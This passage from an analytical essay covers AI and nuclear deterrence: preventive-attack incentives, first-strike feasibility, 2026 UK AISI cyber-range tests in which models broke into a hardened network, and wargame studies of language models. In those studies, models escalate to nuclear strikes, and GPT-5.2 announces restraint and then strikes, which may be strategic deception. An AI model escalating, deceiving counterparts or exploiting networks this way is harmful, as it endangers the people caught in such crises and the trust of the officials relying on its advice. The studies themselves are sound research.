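Reassurance is meant to make peace more attractive than attack. Leaders who expect a decisive defeat may gamble out of desperation, as Japan's did in 1941. Mueller suggests joint development, exchanges of technology and greater transparency. He also considers whether a state might leave its own AI infrastructure vulnerable, as MAIM would require. He doubts the United States could do this easily, because its AI industry is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies. Reassurance is also difficult because reputations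 change slowly and rivals notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

He advises the leading country not to exaggerate how much AGI will increase its power. American politics is moving toward such exaggeration. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is close to the belief that would make a preventive attack look reasonable.

The three approaches can interfere with each other. A state cannot fully protect its data centres and also leave them exposed to reassure its rival, and sharing technology may help the rival prepare an attack. A few measures have almost none of these drawbacks, particularly the ability to trace covert attacks and, in most cases, spare capacity that lets a project recover from damage.

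Two strategies published in 2026 build on that kind of resilience. Under Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and keep up in AI so that neither fell decisively behind. They would also protect their infrastructure and keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape punishment. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the developments that steadied the Cold War rivalry, and proposes to deter conflict by making the AI industry harder to disrupt.

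Both proposals are closer than MAIM to Wohlstetter's case for forces that can survive an attack. But while a missile in a hardened silo stays there until someone launches it, a hardened AI project would keep running if its developers lost control of the system, and outsiders would find it much harder to shut down. Partly for this reason, Mazarr includes work on alignment and control in his strategy, while Hendrycks and Khoja would rather keep projects vulnerable to sabotage. The choice between these approaches depends partly on whether a government fears an attack on its AI more than losing control of it.

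## Whether an AI-aided first strike could end nuclear deterrence

The case for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction rests partly on the fear that a state with superintelligence could attack a nuclear rival and escape retaliation. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that whether this is possible matters more than who builds AGI first. If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of the race will not "rule the world", because its rivals will still be able to destroy its cities. If AGI threatens deterrence, the race is dangerous whoever wins, because governments will take desperate measures to keep their ability to retaliate.

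Losing the AI race would harm a country even if nuclear deterrence survived. Nuclear threats are credible only when a country's vital interests are at stake, so the winner could still use its superior conventional forces in proxy wars. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but they expect its arsenal to keep protecting American territory.

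The survival of deterrence also affects whether racing to AGI makes sense. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Two states get 3 each if both hold back and 2 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. But the 4 depends on the winner being able to dominate the loser, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt. If nuclear deterrence kept the reward for racing alone below 3, a state that trusted its rival to hold back would do better to hold back too.

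### What a disarming strike must achieve

A disarming strike, which strategists call a "splendid first strike", would destroy a rival's nuclear forces before it could use them. The attacker knows where the missile silos are, but needs an almost direct hit on each one before its missile leaves. If the rival plans to launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors detect an attack, the attacker's weapons must also arrive very quickly, or the attacker must disrupt the warning. The attacker must find and destroy submarines and truck-mounted missiles at about the same time. Disabling the rival's command system might delay retaliation, and missile defence might stop some of the surviving weapons.

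A first strike could fail if even one submarine survived. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview by 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 60 per cent chance of destroying all ten. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, it needs a 99.9 per cent chance against each. The chances might not be independent, because a new sensor might expose every submarine at once and a good decoy might save several. The attacker could not find out which would happen without starting the war.

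Strategists disagree about whether a partly successful first strike would be useful at all. According to the classic theory of mutual assured destruction, destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons is pointless because the rest would still devastate the United States. Advocates of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, answer that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. They also think that being able to partly disarm a rival makes American threats more believable. In their view, AI could matter a great deal even if it never made a perfect strike possible.

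The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued for two decades that technology is making attacks on nuclear forces more practical. They warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and they returned to the argument 17 years later, according to American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*. Much of their case rests on accuracy. The distance at which an explosion can crush a silo grows with the cube root of its power, so a missile that lands twice as close needs a warhead only an eighth as powerful. Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation draws on their 2017 work to suggest that very accurate low-yield weapons could keep deaths in the tens of thousands, with little or no fallout, which he thinks would weaken the taboo on nuclear use. But accuracy helps only against targets the attacker can find, so most of the argument about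 AI concerns submarines and mobile missiles.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Seawater blocks radar, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound, which the ocean distorts and background noise masks. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors that react to steel hulls, and radar satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Pimpale proposes large constellations of radar satellites, supplemented by laser satellites that could detect submarines at depths of up to 200 metres.

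Radar can reveal a moving submarine only in some conditions, and lasers need clear weather. Neither can follow a submarine continuously, so Pimpale would add underwater drones. Winter-Levy points out that the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and that most such drones have little endurance and can communicate covertly only over short distances. If a country used millions of fixed sensors, some would have to be in contested waters, where its rival could sabotage them.

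The submarines' owners can also respond by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests using AI-controlled underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine's behaviour. Russia and China can keep their submarines near home, where their own sensors and forces protect them. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, credits his colleague Andrew Lim with the idea that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the great powers could move them into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

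Mobile launchers on land look more vulnerable. They are large trucks that China displays in parades, and intelligence agencies already collect more images than their analysts can study. AI is good at recognising objects in such images. By locating launchers more often, it would also reduce the number of warheads an attacker needs, because in most published models the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be. A launcher that could have driven ten kilometres in any direction since its last sighting might be anywhere in about 314 square kilometres. Halving the time between sightings cuts that area to a quarter.

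Driving a launcher twice as fast restores the original area and does not require advanced AI. Lalwani lists other simple countermeasures, such as netting over roads and decoy trucks, and more provocative ones, such as attacking the satellites. Some countermeasures are themselves dangerous. For example, trucks carrying nuclear missiles are more likely to crash at high speed.

### Attacking command systems and stopping missiles

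An attacker that cannot find all the weapons might try to stop anyone from ordering their use. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in American nuclear command and control, including warning satellites, radars, command posts and communication links. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, too deep for even a direct nuclear hit to destroy. AI could help the attacker most through cyberattacks, which might disable warning systems or block orders.

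A cyberattack on a rival's networks would require access well in advance, and the rival might discover the intruder and conclude that war was coming. The attacker could test its software only on a copy of those networks, and the copy would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the world's most secret systems. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order the crew to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to ensure retaliation after the loss of its leaders. For these reasons, Winter-Levy thinks a cyberattack might give the attacker time for other attacks, but he is less certain about cyberattacks than about any other route.

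Goldstein and Salib observe that the weapons themselves are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly. But they expect threatened governments to consider dangerous ways of guaranteeing retaliation. A government might authorize more officers to launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a code to stop it. A weaker state might also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. Missile defence would be useless against that threat, but how serious the threat is depends on the disputed science of how soot would affect the climate.

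Missile defence must detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them, usually in under half an hour. AI could predict the missiles' paths, help tell warheads from decoys, and speed up the design of better interceptors. But AI needs data to learn what the decoys look like, and the rival will hide or falsify that data. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

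Even a perfect missile defense would leave a rival other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean, and a state could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's cities before a war. Fearon asks why a government that cannot keep out large quantities of drugs should expect to keep out small nuclear devices.

### Whether the defender can keep up

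In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon generalizes from these countermeasures to argue that AGI will not end mutual vulnerability. He first objects to debates that assume AGI can do anything, because no policy could protect anyone from such an AGI. No machine could break the laws of physics, predict a decision that a general makes by privately tossing a coin, or reliably estimate the odds of a one-off operation that depends on thousands of steps nobody has tested together. Fearon concedes that highly effective mind control would defeat his argument, but doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among our five biggest problems.

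Fearon uses North Korea to show what follows if states remain vulnerable to nuclear retaliation. Its population is two per cent of China's and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares war between major powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually won, and a nuclear crisis to an auction where, as in Schelling's brinkmanship, the side that cares more may win by accepting more risk. A state that became immensely rich through AGI therefore still could not safely invade a determined nuclear rival. He concludes that the fear of losing the race to AGI does not justify a reckless arms race or a preventive attack, and he worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups make biological weapons.

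Pimpale disagrees because he thinks the obstacles to a disarming strike are mostly financial. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the attacker can build missiles faster than the defender can afford to stop them. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the defender would have the advantage. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could reduce the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A leading state could then afford huge satellite networks and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

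Pimpale's own evidence suggests that a tenfold saving would be difficult. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent, and production the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. Even if AI made everything except production free, total costs would fall only to between a third and a half of their current level. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale points out that production includes office work and that some components are expensive mainly because of design and testing. For example, a device that helps a satellite orient itself can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Large savings are therefore plausible, but they would have to extend through the whole supply chain.

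The calculation also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. A rival a year behind in AI would make many of the same savings a year later, and it would not have to build a missile for every new interceptor. If it could build a convincing decoy for $10,000, even a $100,000 interceptor would cost ten times as much as the decoy it was fired at. The result therefore depends largely on how well AI can recognise decoys and how long the leader keeps its advantage.

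### Why believing in a first strike is dangerous

Schelling's model of the reciprocal fear of surprise attack shows how AI could destabilise a crisis even if a disarming strike remained impossible. This version adds a value for peace, W, because a state may expect to lose something even if nobody attacks. With S as the value of striking first, B as the value of being struck and p as the perceived chance of attack, waiting is worth (1 − p) × W + p × B, so striking first looks better when

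p > (W − S) ÷ (W − B).

The table keeps B at −100 and changes what the state's leaders believe about the other two values.

| What the leaders believe | W | S | Chance of attack above which striking first looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough enemy weapons would survive to devastate their country | 0 | −90 | 90% |
| AI would let them destroy most of the enemy's weapons | 0 | −30 | 30% |
| The same, but peace would mean losing the AGI race | −20 | −30 | 12.5% |
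| The same, but losing the race would be worse than a nuclear war they started | −40 | −30 | They would strike even without fearing an attack |

These numbers are beliefs and can be wrong. Suppose an AI system convinces a government that a strike has a 75 per cent chance of nearly complete success, worth −10, and a 25 per cent chance of failure, worth −90. The expected value of striking is then −30, so the government will strike once it puts the chance of being attacked above 30 per cent. If the system has missed a few submarines and the strike is bound to fail, the true value of S is −90. At a 40 per cent chance of attack, waiting would have been worth −40, so striking would make the expected outcome more than twice as bad.

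The rival can make the crisis worse even if it does not share the mistake. If it learns that the other government believes a disarming strike would work, it will raise its own estimate of p. It might still have no good reason to strike first, but it could disperse its launchers and prepare to launch on warning. The first government might mistake those steps for preparations to attack and raise its own estimate of p. If both sides believe that AI has given them the advantage, each is ready to strike when its estimate of p reaches 30 per cent and knows that the other may be too.

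New technology makes such mistakes more likely at first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes early "hype periods", when people think a technology works better than it does, and later "trust gaps" that may arise when it works better than people think. A general who trusts a new tracking system too much will overestimate S, while one who distrusts a good system will underestimate it, which is safer in a crisis. According to the article, states that feel confident of their second strike are also likely to take fewer risks with AI in their nuclear forces.

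Uncertainty can make a first strike more or less attractive. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that AI-driven deception could provoke arms racing but also discourage a first strike. A decoy submarine makes a state doubt that its own strike would succeed, which in the model lowers S and makes waiting look better. But a fake attack order planted in the rival's communications would make the state less sure of the rival's intentions, which may raise p and make waiting look worse.

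The model omits negotiation and the hesitation most leaders would feel about killing millions of people based on a calculation. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons. Lalwani asks whether a president would simply accept an AI system's claim to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Fearon thinks a deliberate attempt at a disarming strike is unlikely, and worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis.

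### Ambiguity, speed and windows of vulnerability

Two other contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues disagree about what makes such fear more likely. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks ambiguity does. Governments can count a rival's missiles, but much of its progress in AI is in code, data and private computing clusters, so they may assume the worst. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, and that a faster race could be safer if rivals could follow each other's progress. Published tests and figures on computing power would help them do so. AGI might then reduce misunderstandings by simulating how each side would interpret the other's moves.

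Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, sees speed itself as the danger. Competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and he expects governments to do the same. During the Cold War, the superpowers had years to develop doctrines, contacts between their armed forces and agreements to prevent accidents, but AI could change the strategic situation within weeks. A government might then attack on incomplete information because it thought a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent.

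Kreps's argument depends more on transparency than on speed. If rivals race in secret, moving faster only gives them less time to correct their mistakes about S and p. She acknowledges that a state may lose by being open while its rival hides its work. Brundage's position also has a problem, because slowing the race does not end the uncertainty Kreps describes. Brundage recommends independent tests and advance notice of major new systems, which would reduce ambiguity without speeding up development. Kreps could support these measures too.

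In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani compare how fast AI gives one state a military advantage with how fast its rivals can adapt. If the advantage grows faster than rivals can adapt, a "window of vulnerability" opens. Something similar happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The American navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough for a disarming strike. A very fast takeoff in AI could open a wider window, although armed forces would still need time to test new systems and change their plans.

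Some windows of opportunity for a first strike would be hard for a rival to detect. A rival would notice thousands of new satellites or interceptors and could start to respond before they were ready, but it might not notice that an AI system had learned to find launchers in images the other side already had. A secret advantage of this kind might not frighten the rival, but it could tempt the state that held it to strike. Once governments know that such advantages are possible, they may also fear ones that do not exist, because satellite photographs cannot show whether a rival has improved its software.

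### What the cyber tests of 2026 show

Since Fearon, Kreps and Brundage wrote in 2025, the evidence has changed most for the cyberattack route. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version succeeded twice as often and also completed an attack on simulated industrial controls in three of ten tries. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon completed the company network attack too, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's conclusion that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

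On 1 December, AISI published the results of a much harder test called Zero Energy. The older network contained a deliberate weakness for the models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the new one as a company network with no planted way in and a security design that experts had reviewed. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure, but that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all twelve runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

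The result supports Brundage's concern about speed, because a defence that specialists had spent months preparing failed the first time they tested it against these models. It also supports Kreps's case for published tests, since anyone can now see how much the models have improved. But even AISI, whose job is to test such systems, was surprised, which suggests that outsiders will often misjudge what a rival's unpublished models can do. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

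The test is much weaker evidence about nuclear command. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had no active defenders and that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A nuclear command system has people watching it, and its owner can separate important parts from outside networks and run them on unusual or very old equipment. The models could also fail and try again, whereas a failed attempt on a nuclear command system could reveal the attack. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, but a government attacking a rival would presumably do the same.

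The perfect record is also less conclusive than it sounds. Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically consistent with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent. At that rate, an attacker that had to break into ten systems would get into all of them only about 8 per cent of the time, assuming the outcomes were independent. The models also still fail against harder targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular on tests that included real software and hardware, found that the model solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges and none in the top category.

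Fearon's conclusion therefore still holds despite the cyber results. No cyberattack would help an attacker find a submarine that was silent and out of contact, or stop its crew from opening the prime minister's letter. But one of his supporting arguments needs more work. He suggested that states could protect their command systems by separating them more rigorously from other networks and using strong encryption. Zero Energy shows that a careful design and an expert review can miss routes that a model finds in a day, though it does not show that Fearon's measures would fail. Governments therefore have reason to test their own systems with the best models they can get. Lalwani had already recommended rigorous reviews of nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI could exploit.

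Cheap and effective hacking could make a crisis more dangerous long before it made a disarming strike possible. Suppose a government puts the chance of imminent attack at 10 per cent and then finds an intruder, who might be an ordinary spy, in its command network. If it thinks such an intrusion is five times as likely when an attack is coming, it should raise its estimate to about 36 per cent. That is above the 30 per cent threshold for striking first if the government believes it can disarm its opponent, but far below the 90 per cent threshold if it expects devastating retaliation.

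## How language models escalate in simulated nuclear crises

Armed forces have begun to use language models to sort intelligence and draft options. A model's summary may therefore partly shape how a government interprets an intrusion into its command network. To learn whether such advice might escalate or calm a crisis, researchers have put models in charge of imaginary nuclear states, although none of them proposes giving a model real launch authority.

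### Kahn's ladder

In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a diplomatic quarrel to an all-out nuclear exchange. Some rungs have a firebreak between them, a line that both sides would notice crossing. The clearest is the first use of a nuclear weapon, which Kahn put after rung 20, so more than half of the rungs lie beyond it. A side that expects to come out ahead on the next rung has "escalation dominance" and can press its rival to give way without climbing further.

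A government can escalate deliberately, by choosing a higher rung on the escalation ladder, or accidentally, without deciding to. Inadvertent escalation often happens because the two sides place the same act on different rungs, as when one side bombs a radar station that the other relies on for nuclear warning. A single ladder cannot represent that misunderstanding, because it assumes that both sides place each act on the same rung.

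### Payne's tournament

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, adapted Kahn's ladder for a tournament among three language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two states in the games resembled the superpowers around 1960. State Alpha had 1,944 nuclear warheads and a small army, while State Beta had 347 warheads, 140 divisions and an unpredictable leader.

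Three of the seven scenarios had no deadline. One of these tested an alliance, and two set a rising power against a declining one. The other four scenarios ended after 12 to 20 turns and concerned scarce minerals, fear of a first strike, the survival of a regime and a military standoff.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither model saw the other's announcement or action until both had made their choices. Of the 30 possible actions, eight were concessions or withdrawals, one returned all forces to their starting positions, eleven were diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and ten involved nuclear weapons. The models read a description of each action but did not see the number the program used to rank it. The side that chose the action with the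 higher number generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself, in which neither side went beyond nuclear warnings in 40 turns. The count includes two higher rungs that are threats and not strikes, so it may overstate actual use a little. The models differed more in how far they went and when they won:

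| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Actions that matched the announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Games in which it reached a limited strike or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| All-out nuclear wars | None | 2, both after accidents | 1, by choice |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took, returning forces to their starting positions, made up 6.9 per cent of all choices. Nuclear pressure seldom made a rival back down. After a nuclear warning or anything stronger, the other side moved down the escalation ladder 25 per cent of the time, and after a limited strike or worse it did so less than 20 per cent of the time.

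#### Bluffs, deadlines and accidents

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but at middle levels they went further than announced 70 per cent of the time. Opponents could see a record of its recent moves but did not adjust. Gemini's actions exceeded its announcements about as often as they fell short, so its rivals could learn little from what it announced. GPT-5.2 mostly did what it had announced or less, and in games without a deadline its opponents concluded that they could safely push it.

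GPT-5.2 typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward in open-ended games, but in games with a deadline it typically went as far as threatening the enemy's cities. Its stated reasoning on the last turn of the minerals game included "there is no future turn to recover". GPT-5.2 won six of its twelve games against other models, and all six wins came in games with a deadline. If deadlines made no difference and the wins fell at random, this would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. However, only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' stories.

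In the regime-survival game against Gemini, GPT-5.2 announced a nuclear threat on turn 18 but made only a conventional attack. On turn 19 it announced a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes and chose that action, while Gemini had forecast an all-out conventional effort. Payne describes GPT-5.2 as exploiting its reputation for restraint, but leaves open whether it had planned to. Because GPT-5.2 announced its final move accurately, a sudden change near the deadline explains its behavior at least as well as a long deception.

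An accident then turned those strikes into all-out nuclear war. The program raised nuclear-level choices by one to three rungs with a probability of 5 to 15 per cent, and notified only the player whose move it had changed. At 10 per cent, a game with 20 such choices has an 88 per cent chance of at least one accident, and 86 per cent of the games had one. GPT-5.2's other all-out war began when it chose a final warning and an accident raised that choice to all-out war. The accident rule is close to Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance. A player that spends five turns one rung below all-out war, with a 10 per cent risk of an accident each turn, has a 41 per cent chance of starting an all-out war.

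### A larger test with a calmer result

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked simpler questions many more times. Their team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* in August. Of its 151 scenarios, 76 concern escalation, and the rest are divided equally among arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons and stopping others from acquiring them. The team produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences about the danger that country faced. It put each prompt to eight models five times, for about 380,000 answers.

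In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear force. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Jensen and colleagues consider the rarity of nuclear use consistent with the taboo that Tannenwald describes, whereas Payne concluded that the taboo did not restrain his models.

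The two results conflict less than they seem, because Payne counted games while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. A typical game in the tournament involved about 30 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, 45 per cent of games would include it at least once. For 95 per cent of games to include it, the chance per choice would have to be about 10 per cent. Much of the gap therefore comes from what each study counted, and the design of the games probably explains much of the rest.

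The models' answers in the benchmark were also unstable. All five runs of the same escalation prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. On 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek the figure was 42 per cent. The advice also varied by country. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the advice to North Korea, 20 per cent to Pakistan and 10 per cent to the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike significantly increased the rate of nuclear recommendations for three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

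Work on the subject goes back to 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran wargames between invented countries. Most models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. The models in both studies are now several generations old, and newer ones have also replaced the ones Payne tested, so the scores matter less than what caused them.

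### What produces the escalation

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. Until one side used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat, so a player who wanted its gravest threats to count had a reason to use a nuclear weapon first. The models did not know the formula, but they could see the territory shift after each turn. A player could even win by attacking the enemy's cities, unless both sides did so on the same turn. In Brodie's terms, the game offered a gain, G, but gave very little weight to C, the damage from retaliation. A player about to lose at a deadline had little more to lose by gambling, whereas a real government in that position could still lose its cities.

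Some of the briefings also encouraged escalation. In the first-strike scenario, both sides read that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that success required decisive nuclear action. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war only once, on the fourth turn of that scenario, and may have been mostly following its briefing. But Claude, playing the same scenario against Gemini, began by returning its forces to their starting positions because the intelligence was uncertain. Payne argues from such differences that the Cold War setting did not steer the outcome. The differences show that the setting did not determine the outcome by itself, but it could still have made all three models more aggressive.

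Training text may also affect how models escalate. Payne suggests that the models absorbed Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable, and that later training to avoid harmful answers explains GPT-5.2's restraint when it had no deadline. He could not check either idea because the companies do not disclose enough about their training. In a study by Touchent, which Jensen and colleagues cite, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, a possible sign that training text matters. A better tournament would run every scenario with and without a deadline, penalize whoever starts a nuclear war, and repeat each game many times.

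#### Comparing models with people

Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same games, so their results cannot show that models are more warlike than humans. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to give people the same briefings, actions and rules. They would need many participants, because experts disagree sharply on such questions, and would have to ask some of them twice to learn whether human advice is more consistent than a model's. Even then, the participants might not act as they would in a real crisis, because they would know that nobody will die.

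Comparing models with people would also not test the most likely use of these systems, which is advising officials. A more useful experiment would compare the decisions of teams of officials who receive a model's advice with those of teams who don't. If the advised teams threatened nuclear use more often, that would matter even if the model on its own was more cautious than the average general. A model's alarming score in a tournament would matter much less if officials ignored its advice.

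### Which states would take risks with AI

Whether governments use AI in their nuclear forces depends on their fears as well as on the quality of the models. So in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a surprise attack has more reason to automate its warning and launch systems.

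Suppose a government puts the chance of a surprise attack at 1 per cent a year, and automation would add a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of launching by mistake. If the government thinks a mistaken launch is as bad as being unable to retaliate after an attack, automation is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being able to retaliate by more than ten percentage points (0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001). A state with submarines safely at sea might gain one point from automation, while a state with a few exposed launchers might gain fifty.

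Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted to automate. Russia is harder to explain, because it has a large arsenal but is developing the uncrewed Poseidon torpedo, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. He attributes this to Russia's belief that its conventional forces are weaker than America's, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because outsiders cannot directly observe a government's confidence in its forces. If they infer that confidence from the government's choices about automation, no choice could count as evidence against the theory.

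He also expects autocrats to find automation attractive because it lets them depend less on soldiers who might turn against them. He weighs these incentives against the usual caution of armed forces, which want systems that work and dislike giving up control of their most destructive weapons.

#### Too much trust, then too little

Horowitz considers the early hype the most dangerous stage in a technology's life, because people then trust the technology too much. In one experiment he cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when accurate instruments showed it was wrong. In 2003, American crews shot down friendly aircraft because they put too much trust in the Patriot missile system's ability to tell friend from foe. Such trust is particularly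 risky in nuclear warning, because an AI system would have to learn from simulated attacks.

The trust gap that can follow accidents and disappointments is also harmful. Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better breech-loaders were ready. In a nuclear crisis, an officer who distrusted a good AI system might ignore its evidence that an alarm was false. With experience, expectations should come to match performance, which Horowitz calls calibration. He thinks training can speed this up, and that a little remaining distrust may be a useful safeguard in missile warning.

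Language models may make calibration harder than his account suggests, because companies replace them so quickly that an officer who has learned where one model goes wrong may be using another within months. The same model also sometimes gives opposite recommendations when asked the same question several times, but someone who asks only once sees a single confident recommendation.

### AI as an adviser to people in a hurry

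AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) criticises studies like Payne's for giving AI a decision that no leader would hand over. It argues that politicians trust their own judgement too much to delegate the most important choice of their lives, and that autocrats are even less willing to share power. Armed forces also have little use for AI in choosing nuclear targets, which are mostly large, fixed and selected in advance. In a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none concerned nuclear decisions. Most nuclear states have also pledged to keep humans in control.

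The Soviet Perimeter system is a partial exception. By most accounts, if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Soviet leaders were apparently willing to arrange that in advance, though people would still make the final decision. The article's prediction about leaders seems sound overall, but AI could still affect a decision long before anyone considers ordering a launch.

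AI Frontiers predicts that AI will make war between humans more likely, partly through miscalculation and speed. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an incoming nuclear strike and decide how to respond. Hypersonic missiles that use AI to steer around sensors and defences could cut that to less than ten minutes. People under such pressure tend to settle on the first idea proposed. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, Kennedy's advisers had days to deliberate, and they dropped some of their most dangerous early suggestions.

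An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how a language model can mislead people who remain in charge. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report that circulated across the US military during the war with Iran and said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a language model to produce the report, and the military prepared to intercept the ship by force, according to Biddle (2026) in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. Mehta (2026) writes in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* that officials found the error shortly before the planned operation.

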